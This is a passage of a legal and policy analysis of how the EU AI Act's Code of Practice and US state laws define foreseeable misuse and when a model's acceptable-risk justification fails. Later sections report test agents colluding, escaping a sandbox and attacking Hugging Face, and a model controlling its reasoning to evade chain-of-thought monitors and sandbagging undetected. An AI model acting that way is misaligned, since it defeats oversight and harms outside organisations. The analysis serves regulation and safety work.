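Point 13 of *Article 3*, the European Commission's official online copy of the Act's definitions, similarly defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from an AI system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as requiring providers to anticipate such misuse and take state-of-the-art measures against it. But White & Case's *EU AI Act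 Handbook* (2025) lists this definition among the core concepts the Act leaves unclear. The criticism seems fair, since the definition relies on foreseeable behaviour to explain foreseeable misuse.

Article 3(13) also applies only to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool. The provider states a system's intended purpose in the instructions and sales material, and misuse is any use outside that purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The same model can write poems, repair software and explain how viruses spread, and its developer markets it for that range of uses.

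Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk, refers to the reasonably foreseeable negative *effects* of a model. A provider therefore has to start with possible harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and work back to what could cause it. The cause may be a crime, an ordinary use on a very large scale, or a malfunction with no user involved. Recital 110 of the Act adds that misuse, the model's autonomy, its access to tools and the way the provider releases it all influence systemic risk.

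A provider can't narrow the range of foreseeable uses by writing restrictive terms of service. A ban on using the model for hacking is evidence that the provider foresaw hacking. The Code requires each Model Report to list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and the AI Office could reasonably expect the risk estimate to cover every misuse on that list.

### The wording in California and New York

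California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to very serious harm in one of several listed ways. New York's RAISE Act contained a different test when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but later amendments brought its wording close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

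| Law | Test | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | Actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects | Significant impact on the Union market, without a figure |
| California, SB 53 | Foreseeable and material risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Misuse by others that is reasonably foreseeable as a *probable* consequence | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

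California's definition omits "reasonably", but this probably makes little difference, because a court is unlikely to expect a developer to foresee more than is reasonable. Its use of "material" matters more, since it lets a developer disregard very small risks. The EU definition does not expressly allow this.

California's definition requires a single incident, so it excludes harm that builds up over many smaller ones. In the hospital example from earlier sections, criminals with an unprotected model would cause €115 million of additional damage a year through many attacks of about €3 million each. No single attack comes near California's $1 billion threshold, so the definition doesn't cover them, while the EU's covers risks that spread at scale. California also counts cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, which excludes attacks that criminals direct closely.

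New York's original test required misuse to be both foreseeable and probable, two ideas that negligence law treats separately. A developer could have conceded that misuse was foreseeable and still escaped responsibility because it wasn't probable. The original version also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, so neither state now requires a developer to show before release that a model's risk is acceptable, whereas the Code does.

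### How the standard fixes what an estimate covers

Leaving out a single use can change whether a model's risk is judged acceptable. In the hospital example, safeguards that let through 5 percent of misuse leave €5.75 million of added damage a year, against a budget of €20 million. Suppose this figure assumes that people reach the model only through the company's chat page. If a software firm then connects the model to a tool that scans networks automatically, and attackers can make four times as many attempts, the damage rises to €23 million. The company's justification was wrong from the day of release if it should have expected such a tool. Otherwise, the justification was sound at the time, but the new tool may invalidate it.

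Under recital (b) of the Code, a provider should consider in its assessment, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the architecture of the systems that will integrate the model, the software around it and the computing power available when it runs.

Appendix 3.2 applies this principle to testing. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the relevant misuse actors. If the scenario involves an organised gang with months to prepare, two days of prompting by one employee would not be enough. Testers must also match the context in which people are likely to use the model, including its tools. This covers integrations that the provider plans or is considering. It also covers integrations that people already use with similar models, if the provider knows about them and can't rule out similar use of its own model.

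The condition "if the provider knows" is weaker than an objective standard, but providers can't simply remain ignorant, because Samwald and colleagues also require them to gather information through methods such as web searches, market analyses and incident databases. A provider that does this properly will know the common integrations. It must also explain in the Model Report its assumptions about how people will use the model, so the AI Office can check whether they leave anyone out.

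The AI Office will find it harder to point to an accepted method for drawing up the list. Ziosi and colleagues consider existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature. They find that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios, and they leave open how developers should do so in practice.

### Public weights, new tools and rare attackers

When a provider publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can train the model further. People routinely remove a public model's refusals this way, at low cost, so a provider has to expect it. The Code requires safeguards to withstand such attacks, taking into account how the provider releases the model. In the hospital example, the company would have to assume that determined criminals face no safeguards, which brings the added damage back to €115 million. The model would fail unless it was much less capable.

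It is less clear whether a provider must foresee modifications that add new abilities. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A group that used a tenth of the original computation to specialise a public model in hacking would fall below that threshold, so only the original provider would have to assess the result. The original provider should therefore treat such specialisation as foreseeable, at least where people have already done the same to similar models. It could hardly predict that someone would use as much computation to retrain the model as it had used to build it.

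A downstream company may also give a model tools that its provider never tested. The provider need only predict the kind of tool, not the particular product. If other companies already let similar models run code, make payments or operate laboratory equipment, the provider should expect someone to try the same with its model. A contract that forbids this reduces the risk only as far as the provider can detect violations and cut off access. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have no standard way to list a system's dependencies or to divide responsibility where components meet, so a provider may learn of an integration only after something has gone wrong.

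Well-resourced attackers, such as a state's intelligence service, are rare but clearly foreseeable. The Code requires a provider to include "other expected threat actors", besides insiders and ordinary criminal groups, when it decides whom its security must withstand. This doesn't mean that the provider must be able to stop every state. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that such an attacker steals the model and passes it to the criminals, who then use it without filters. In the hospital example, this adds about €2.2 million to the expected damage (2 percent of the difference between €115 million and €5.75 million). The total of about €7.9 million is still within the budget, so including this attacker, as the company should, doesn't make the model unacceptable. A spy service might also have worse plans than attacking hospitals, and those need a separate estimate.

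### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for solutions to the tasks in a test of their hacking ability. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports, citing METR, that 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

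OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report show how much the company could have known at each stage of the incident. It involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents got out mainly through Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran so that agents could install software without open access to the internet.

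| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another in Artifactory |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders trace the activity to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that OpenAI needn't stop it |
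| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails under the load, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and discloses its role |

This kind of incident was foreseeable before May, even if it was unprecedented. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who called it "unprecedented", and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI agent system designing and carrying out such an attack. But the Code, which OpenAI signed in 2025, counts AI models among possible insider threats, calls for sandboxes (isolated test environments) to stop models from copying themselves out, and names collusion between models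 as a source of risk. SB 53 requires large developers to address the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight.

OpenAI also knew about the factors that led to the incident. It acknowledges in its account that, for at least a decade, AI systems have exploited shortcuts to earn rewards. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the unreleased model's training had made it unusually persistent and collaborative. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The test ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. If a persistent model is good at hacking, faces a task it can't complete and has one shared service within reach, it will plausibly attack that service.

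OpenAI states in its technical report that it meant its network controls to address unauthorised outbound activity, among other risks. The House of Lords considered a similar situation in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), where young offenders escaped from a supervised work party on an island and damaged a yacht. It held that the Home Office owed the yacht's owners a duty of care, partly because the supervising officers were there to prevent this kind of escape and damage. A company that builds a sandbox likewise can't easily claim that it had no reason to expect an escape.

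A diligent provider might still have thought in April that an escape was unlikely and that the sandbox was good enough. Nobody could have named Hugging Face as the target or known about flaws in Artifactory that its own developer had missed. The scale of the agents' cooperation was also new.

That defence became weak on 26 May and was very hard to maintain after 27 June. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The company says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, although responders had identified it a week earlier. Under an objective standard, this explanation does little to excuse OpenAI, because a diligent company makes sure that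 such information reaches the people who decide whether to resume a test.

Hindsight makes accidents look more predictable than they were. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two patients who were paralysed in 1947 after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. The Court of Appeal found no negligence because nobody knew of the danger at the time, and Lord Denning warned against judging the accident with "1954 spectacles". By 1954, a hospital that stored anaesthetic the same way would have had no excuse. OpenAI's position is much worse than the hospital's because the warnings of May and June came before the attack.

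Since 21 July, other providers have had to expect that agents in a test may share what they find and attack outside organisations. Under the Code, a serious incident with a similar model can be a reason for a provider to update its own Model Report, so competitors can't treat the attack as a problem for OpenAI alone. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and warns in its technical report that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents. After this public warning, a provider of a capable model would struggle to justify a risk estimate in which every attacker runs a single agent.

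### Similar admissions by Anthropic and Meta

ITPro reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said their own AI systems had also gone rogue. Now that three companies have admitted to such incidents, a provider can no longer treat them as too unusual to foresee.

A test can also go wrong in a simpler way than OpenAI's did. Engineers often misconfigure software, and if they mistakenly give a model internet access when it has instructions to attack a test target, it can attack a real one without any unusual tendency to escape. Such an accident would be more clearly foreseeable than the attack on Hugging Face because it requires less of the model.

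### Novel technology and the precautionary principle

Foreseeability depends on experience, and people have little experience with a new technology. Hospitals learned that anaesthetic could be contaminated through cracks in its glass ampoules only after two patients were paralysed. If providers have to guard only against what they can foresee, each new kind of accident will harm people before providers have to prevent it. That may be tolerable when the danger is a stray cricket ball, but a pandemic might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. The standard can also discourage testing, because a provider that runs fewer tests knows about fewer dangers.

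The Code's duties to search for information and to run open-ended tests deal with much of the last problem. For the rest, the Code relies on the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious risk before the science is complete. Recital (g) recognises the importance of this principle and concludes that providers should extrapolate current trends in adoption and in research and development when they identify systemic risks. If the number of companies running agents on its model is doubling every few months, a provider therefore can't wait until that number reaches a million to consider the risks. Extrapolation would have helped a provider expect more capable agents in 2026, but it would not have helped it foresee a danger with no precursor in existing trends.

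Providers may worry that too many misuses will count as reasonably foreseeable. Someone can always imagine another misuse, and if a provider had to assume the worst about each one, even a harmless model such as a chess tutor would be unacceptable. In other fields, EU courts have required some evidence of a risk, but not proof, before authorities take precautions. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists hadn't proved that it endangered people. It also held that authorities can't base a precautionary measure on a purely hypothetical risk.

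A provider could apply the same idea by including a use in its estimate if someone has done it with a similar model, the provider's own tests show that it is possible, a trend may make it possible before the next assessment, or credible outsiders have published a reasoned warning. Under this rule, the escape of OpenAI's agents belonged in the estimate by 26 May at the latest, while the trance-inducing model would stay out.

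A model can pass even when its provider includes a terrible scenario, as long as the scenario doesn't add too much risk. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of €10 billion in damage adds €10,000 a year to the expected damage, which is trivial against a budget of €20 million. But a thousand separate scenarios like this would add €10 million, half the budget, so a provider should estimate remote dangers in groups before dismissing them individually.

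## When a justification of acceptable risk stops holding

Before release, a provider has to account for the uses and misuses it can reasonably foresee. Under Measure 7.2, point 2, its Model Report must also name the reasonably foreseeable conditions after release under which the justification "would no longer hold".

These invalidating conditions describe changes that are too large for the safety margin, which absorbs only small ones. Some of these large changes are gradual, and others are single events, such as the theft of the model.

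### The observation that would use up a margin

In the earlier example, a provider's safeguards were adequate for a task horizon of up to 16 hours. The provider allowed for the horizon growing 2.83-fold over six months and for tests understating it by a factor of two, so it could accept a measured horizon of at most 2.8 hours. Suppose it releases a model with a measured horizon of 2.5 hours.

If the provider repeats the same tests after release, the tests may still understate the model's horizon by half, so a result of 8 hours could mean a true horizon of 16 hours, which would use up the margin. The provider shouldn't wait for that result. If the model scores 6 hours two months after release, at the expected pace it would pass 8 hours in less than two more months, before the next full assessment. The provider can calculate a warning line by dividing 8 hours by the growth factor it expects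 before that assessment.

| Months after release | Growth still to come | Result that calls for action | Expected result for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83-fold | 2.8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 2 | 2-fold | 4.0 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 4 | 1.41-fold | 5.7 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 6 | None | 8.0 hours | 7.1 hours |

If the provider needs a month to turn a test result into a restriction, the model could improve by another 19 percent in that time, so even the last limit should be about 6.7 hours.

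Other observations would also invalidate this justification. If an outside evaluator with better tools measured more than 5.7 hours in the first week, the expected growth alone would take the model past 16 hours. A doubling time of less than about 3.6 months, which is roughly the pace reported for new models in November 2026, would also use up the margin. A provider that keeps training its model should therefore list faster growth as a condition under which the justification stops holding.

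### Assumptions and defeating evidence

Measure 7.2 requires the kind of argument that safety engineers call a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If the context changes, the argument may fail even though the system is the same.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed a method of testing such arguments by looking for *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt them. A defeater can challenge the claim, the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, a provider might claim that its safeguards stop 95 percent of misuse and cite its own tests as evidence.

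| What the defeater attacks | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | Usage logs show that a fifth of misuse gets through |
| The evidence | The testers used a stricter filter than the one in the product |
| The step from evidence to claim | Criminals start spreading a task over many accounts, which no tester tried |

Providers will probably think first of evidence that the claim is false, but such evidence often appears only after people have done harm. A new method of attack can become known earlier, for example when someone publishes it. A good list of conditions therefore includes developments that would make the tests irrelevant, as well as attacks that prove them wrong.

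Developers of self-driving vehicles already monitor their safety cases in operation. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that requires indicators that detect possible violations of a safety case's claims. If the claim is that a car keeps a metre away from cyclists, an indicator could count how often it comes closer. In related work on *dynamic safety cases*, engineers revise the argument as evidence arrives from operation. But the paper found no published pattern for linking UL 4600's indicators to a safety case, so AI providers can't simply copy a mature method.

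To tell when a justification has stopped holding, providers can start from the assumptions about use that they already have to explain in the Model Report. For each assumption, they can ask what they would expect to observe if it were false. METR's example framework calls for a full reassessment if the "underlying assumptions" of the acceptance decision materially change.

### A vague condition and a usable one

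A provider could technically satisfy point 2 with a sentence such as "the justification may no longer hold if our safeguards become materially less effective". That is true of every model, and because "materially" is undefined, people could still be arguing about whether the condition has been met while the filters fail. The table compares this sentence with a condition for the hospital example, using illustrative numbers.

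| | Vague condition | Usable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Safeguards become materially less effective | At least 20 of 200 weekly attack attempts get past the filters |
| Responsible person | "The company" | The head of safeguard testing |
| Action | "Appropriate measures" | Limit hacking features to vetted users within 48 hours and begin a Model Report update |
| If nobody checks | Nothing happens | A missed test counts as a failed one |

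The threshold of 20 comes from the risk estimate. The company measured a leak rate of 5 percent, which would let about 10 of 200 attempts through, and its budget allows 17 percent, or about 35. If the true rate stays at 5 percent, weekly tests would cause a false alarm about once in seven years. If it rises to 17 percent, a single test would detect the problem more than 99 percent of the time. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble those of real attackers, so the testers have to add new methods as criminals invent them.

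The responsible person needs the authority to restrict a profitable feature. Samwald and colleagues presume that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who oversees risk monitoring doesn't also run research or product development. It makes sense to keep the person who decides whether a condition has occurred separate from those roles too.

A fixed trigger may sometimes force a company to overreact. The company can limit the harm by making the automatic action temporary and reversible, and following it with a proper investigation. A trigger can also miss a danger that nobody listed in advance, so the company still needs a broader duty to reconsider its justification.

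### Updating the Model Report

Measure 7.6 contains that broader duty. A provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition that the provider listed under point 2 has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or *affordances* (such as its access to tools) have changed or will change materially.
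- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because better test methods have appeared.

The last four apply even if the provider lists no conditions at all. By listing a condition, a provider agrees in advance that an event is serious enough to call the justification into question. Otherwise, its safety staff might have to argue the point after the event, and might lose. Providers therefore have a reason to keep the list short. The AI Office could counter this by treating an obvious omission as a weakness in the original justification.

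If the provider itself changes the model, it must finish the full assessment and the update before the changed version goes on the market. Such changes can come soon after a launch. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI released "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after releasing the model. It added an appendix about dots to the model's *system card*, a public document on the model's capabilities and safety. The card's change log doesn't show whether OpenAI also updated the Model Report it must give the AI Office.

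For changes outside the provider's control, the provider only has to complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time". Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so a careful update could easily take more than a month. The Code doesn't expressly require the provider to restrict the model in the meantime, so a condition should come with an action that takes effect immediately.

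Providers must update the report on each of their most capable models every six months, unless a better model will replace it within a month, it qualifies as a similarly safe or safer model, or its capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. The last exception is too generous, because criminals may have learned to get past the filters of an unchanged model. The provider would still have to update the report if it knew about this, but it might find out only through a scheduled review.

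According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to reassess at least every six months whether to update these reports. If that is accurate, this commitment is weaker than the Code, which requires the update itself unless an exception applies.

### Risks that will soon be unacceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a provider must also act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will "soon" stop being acceptable. The Code doesn't define "soon", but a sensible reading is that it means within the time the provider would need to put the next set of safeguards in place, because a later warning would be of little use.

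The Code's forecasts of when a provider will reach its next tier help the provider apply this test. Suppose the next tier for cyber offence begins at a time horizon of 16 hours, and the provider's best model has a measured horizon of 2.5 hours but a true horizon that could be as long as 5. If horizons double every four months, the provider will reach the tier in about 7 to 11 months. If the doubling time could be from three to seven months, the range widens to about 5 to 19 months. A provider that needs nine months to build the next tier's safeguards should start now, and may have to delay a model if it reaches the tier at the early end of the forecast.

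Forecasts can also become out of date. The Code requires providers to make best efforts to collect information for them through *post-market monitoring*, which means observing a model after release. If a new model measures 6 hours when the forecast implied 4, the provider has learned that the date for reaching the tier is closer than forecast, even though no model has reached it yet.

A justification based on comparison with a safe reference model can also fail. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the assessments it skipped. During that time, the newer model could stay on the market without the outside evaluation that the comparison had exempted it from. This may be harmless if the provider only lacks information about the reference model. But if the reference model has turned out to be dangerous, the newer model's justification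 has probably failed too, and Measures 4.2 and 7.6 still apply. The six-month deadline is therefore best read as covering only the paperwork and tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and the monitoring of written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they act. Developers use other models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. A justification that relies on such monitoring holds only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing and the model can't easily control what it reveals.

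In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning, compared with earlier models. In one set of tests, models were told to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, while they answered a question. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time, against 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. A model with that much control could also leave incriminating details out of its reasoning. Astra also writes shorter reasoning and can do harder tasks without writing any.

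Monitors with access only to Astra's actions, however, did better than they had with Sol. When testers told Astra to sabotage a task and hide the sabotage, it almost never got past a sensitive monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions. But it sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that would page OpenAI's security team, and it could deliberately underperform in tests without specialised monitors detecting it. Most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows more about what Astra can do than what it tends to do.

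OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring as a further protection behind alignment, meaning the model's tendency to behave as intended. On that view, the finding weakens the justification but doesn't defeat it. As evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol, OpenAI reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, which produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. However, an automated monitor assigned those flags, so a model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer of them without being better aligned. The problem is only partial, because a monitor can detect many serious acts, such as deleting data, without reading any reasoning.

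Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of its samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. Apollo therefore didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Providers could have foreseen this loss. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". In November 2025, METR's example framework required reasoning to stay monitorable for one of its tiers, and the Code gives less legible reasoning as an example of what a Model Report should disclose. A provider that relied on this monitoring in 2026 had good reason to list its decline as an invalidating condition.

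OpenAI has published something close to such a condition. The company says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that alignment holds in unfamiliar situations. But it doesn't state the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell when a model has reached it. OpenAI already has the measurements to state one. For example, it could promise to suspend a model's unsupervised use of tools if monitors with full access caught fewer than 95 percent of instructed sabotage attempts.

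OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the EU and California, comes closer to a measurable limit in its tiers for loss of control. The second tier covers models with roughly expert-level abilities that can "reliably evade detection", including by chain-of-thought monitors, but the description doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to count as reliable. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It also says it documents the foreseeable conditions under which a justification may no longer hold, but the framework gives no examples there. The public may never see these conditions, because the Code only requires published summaries of Model Reports to include high-level descriptions of assessment results and mitigations.

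OpenAI's Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI is fairly confident that this architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Even so, several experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. A shared standard would also give the AI Office a limit to check each provider's conditions against.

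### Models that nobody can recall

Measure 4.2 of the Code lists withdrawal and recall among the steps a provider can take. Neither works once people have downloaded a model's weights. The provider can remove the files from its website, warn potential victims and help them defend themselves, but the downloaded copies still work. The provider's security duties under the Code also end when it publishes the weights.

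The justification for an open release therefore has to hold for as long as the copies remain dangerous. Suppose better tools and further training by outsiders double a model's task horizon every year. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and reassesses it every six months, the growth factor is 1.41 and, with the factor of two for weak tests, the highest acceptable measurement is 5.7 hours. If the company publishes the weights and wants the same justification to hold for three years, the growth factor is 8 and the highest acceptable measurement falls to 1 hour.

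This sum may be too strict, because the defences of hospitals and other targets will probably improve too in three years. Open release also lets any researcher examine the model, so outsiders may find its dangers sooner. The Code accepts public weights as a way of giving evaluators access. But finding dangers early helps much less when the provider can't act on them.

For an open model, the most useful conditions are those the provider can check before publishing the weights. The provider could first offer the model through its own servers for several months, watch for the conditions it has listed, and publish the weights only if none has occurred.

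### Providers that notice late

A company may also have an incentive not to monitor closely, because if it discovers that a condition has occurred, it may have to restrict a profitable model. The reasonable time for an update begins only when the provider "becomes aware" of the grounds for one, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one with good monitoring.

The provider must update its justification once it is aware of grounds for believing that the justification has failed, even if it hasn't yet concluded that it has. A company that knows criminals are getting past its filters therefore can't delay the update by postponing the meeting at which it would draw that conclusion. The Code is less clear about whose knowledge counts when responders know something that senior leaders don't, as at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. A condition that names the person staff must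 inform would prevent some of these disputes.

The Code also requires a provider to give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any available chains of thought, unless the similarly-safe exemption applies. The provider can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This makes it harder for the provider to remain ignorant of its model's risks, although it still sets the criteria for selecting the evaluators.

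Evaluators may also miss misuse that appears only in the provider's usage logs. For those conditions, the provider should commit to a date for each check and send the AI Office the result even when nothing has changed. The AI Office would then notice a missing result, whereas under the present rules it can't tell whether a provider has found no problem or hasn't looked.

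## Acceptability for very capable models

A provider can name the conditions that would invalidate its justification only if the justification was sound to begin with. The usual justification for weaker models was that they couldn't do the harm in question, but some models released in 2026 can.

### The loss of the argument from inability

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways for Google DeepMind to argue that a model is safe from misuse. In the *inability* argument, tests show that the model lacks the skills to cause the harm. If the model has those skills, testers attack its safeguards, and the company uses the results to argue that the safeguards are strong enough.

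Losing the inability argument makes acceptability harder to define, for reasons that can be set out step by step:

1. A provider may release a model only if it can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. A model without a dangerous ability adds little to that danger, whoever uses it and however it tends to behave.
3. A provider can gather evidence of inability by setting the model tasks that are easier than the real harm and watching it fail.
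4. In some fields, the most capable models no longer fail.
5. In those fields, the provider has to argue that its safeguards will hold, that the model won't misbehave, or that the benefits justify the risk.
6. Each of these claims is harder to verify than inability.

Showing that a model was incapable of causing a given harm settled several questions at once. If a model can't find software flaws, its provider doesn't need to know how many criminals would get past the filters, or what the model would do if nobody were watching. The evidence was never perfect, because tests can fail to bring out everything a model can do (under-elicitation). A provider also loses this argument one field at a time, and may still be able to use it for biology after losing it for hacking.

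The last step is the most open to dispute. People trust surgeons, who could easily kill their patients, because of their training and character. But a hospital can check a surgeon's record over many years, while a provider usually has only weeks to judge a new model.

To test safeguards, a provider has to guess what attackers will do. Real attackers may work much harder than testers, so Shah and colleagues want testers to have advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They also want the testers to be separate from the team that built the safeguards. These advantages act as a kind of safety margin, but nobody knows how wide it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such tests measure how hard it is to reach the dangerous ability, and that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

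A model's good behaviour in a few hundred test cases proves little about how it will behave in millions of real ones. If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1 percent (with 95 percent confidence). At that rate, a model given a million tasks a day would misbehave about 10,000 times a day. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

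Benefits are no easier to verify. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The experts concluded that benefits might outweigh some increases in risk, but that nobody could yet measure benefits well enough for a reasonable comparison.

### Few accidents and saturated tests

In most industries, regulators can check a safety argument against past accidents. Caputo and colleagues expect this to become possible for hacking, because attackers will break into weak systems before strong ones, and victims report many of the attacks. For loss of control, Ziosi and colleagues find no relevant historical data.

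The near misses of 2026 provide limited evidence. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. These cases prove that models can do this during tests, but they don't show how often such a break-in would lead to a disaster. The list may also be incomplete. Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies until the *Wall Street Journal* inquired, about four months after the event.

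Tests of dangerous abilities can also become too easy to measure a model's full ability, as METR's time horizon tasks did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the tasks in training, so the company built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

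Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems, and they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A well-organised document can then give a false sense of safety. The Code still requires a justification, so the best a provider can do is state plainly which dangers it could not model.

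### How rare outcomes dominate expected harm

In the hospital example, a model whose safeguards let through 5 percent of misuse added €5.75 million of expected damage a year, against a budget of €20 million. Suppose the same model could also contribute to two much rarer outcomes. The figures for these outcomes are invented.

| Outcome | Chance per year | Damage | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
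| Attacks on hospitals | Certain | €5.75 million | €5.75 million |
| Major attack on infrastructure | 1 in 1,000 | €2 billion | €2 million |
| Disaster on the scale of a pandemic | 1 in 1 million | €10 trillion | €10 million |

The total of €17.75 million is within the budget, but more than half of it comes from an event that will almost certainly never happen. If the yearly chance of the pandemic-scale disaster were 1 in 100,000, the total would be about €108 million, more than five times the budget. No one can distinguish these two probabilities from experience, because ruling out the higher one with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 years of use without a disaster.

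The total also depends on where the analyst stops listing outcomes. Suppose the analyst keeps adding disasters, each ten times as damaging as the one before. If each is a tenth as likely as the one before, each adds another €10 million, and the total grows as long as the list does. If each is a twentieth as likely, the contributions halve each time, and the whole series adds less than €20 million, however long it is. If each is a fifth as likely, the contributions double each time. Nobody has the data to tell which of these patterns fits AI.

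A limit on individual risk has the opposite fault. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's yearly risk would be one in a million, a level the Health and Safety Executive calls broadly acceptable. Yet the expected number of deaths would be about 8,000 a year, and a single failure would end humanity. The regulator chose that level with industrial hazards in mind, and those don't threaten most of the population.

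### Weitzman and Nordhaus on unbounded losses

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) analyzes losses that have no upper bound. Nobody knows exactly how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, and there is too little data to establish how widely the possible values are spread. Weitzman showed that not knowing the spread produces a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme warming falls only slowly as the warming gets worse. He combined this with a standard economic assumption that a loss hurts people more the poorer they already are, and that the hurt grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The harm then grows faster than its probability falls, so the expected loss is infinite. In theory, society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk.

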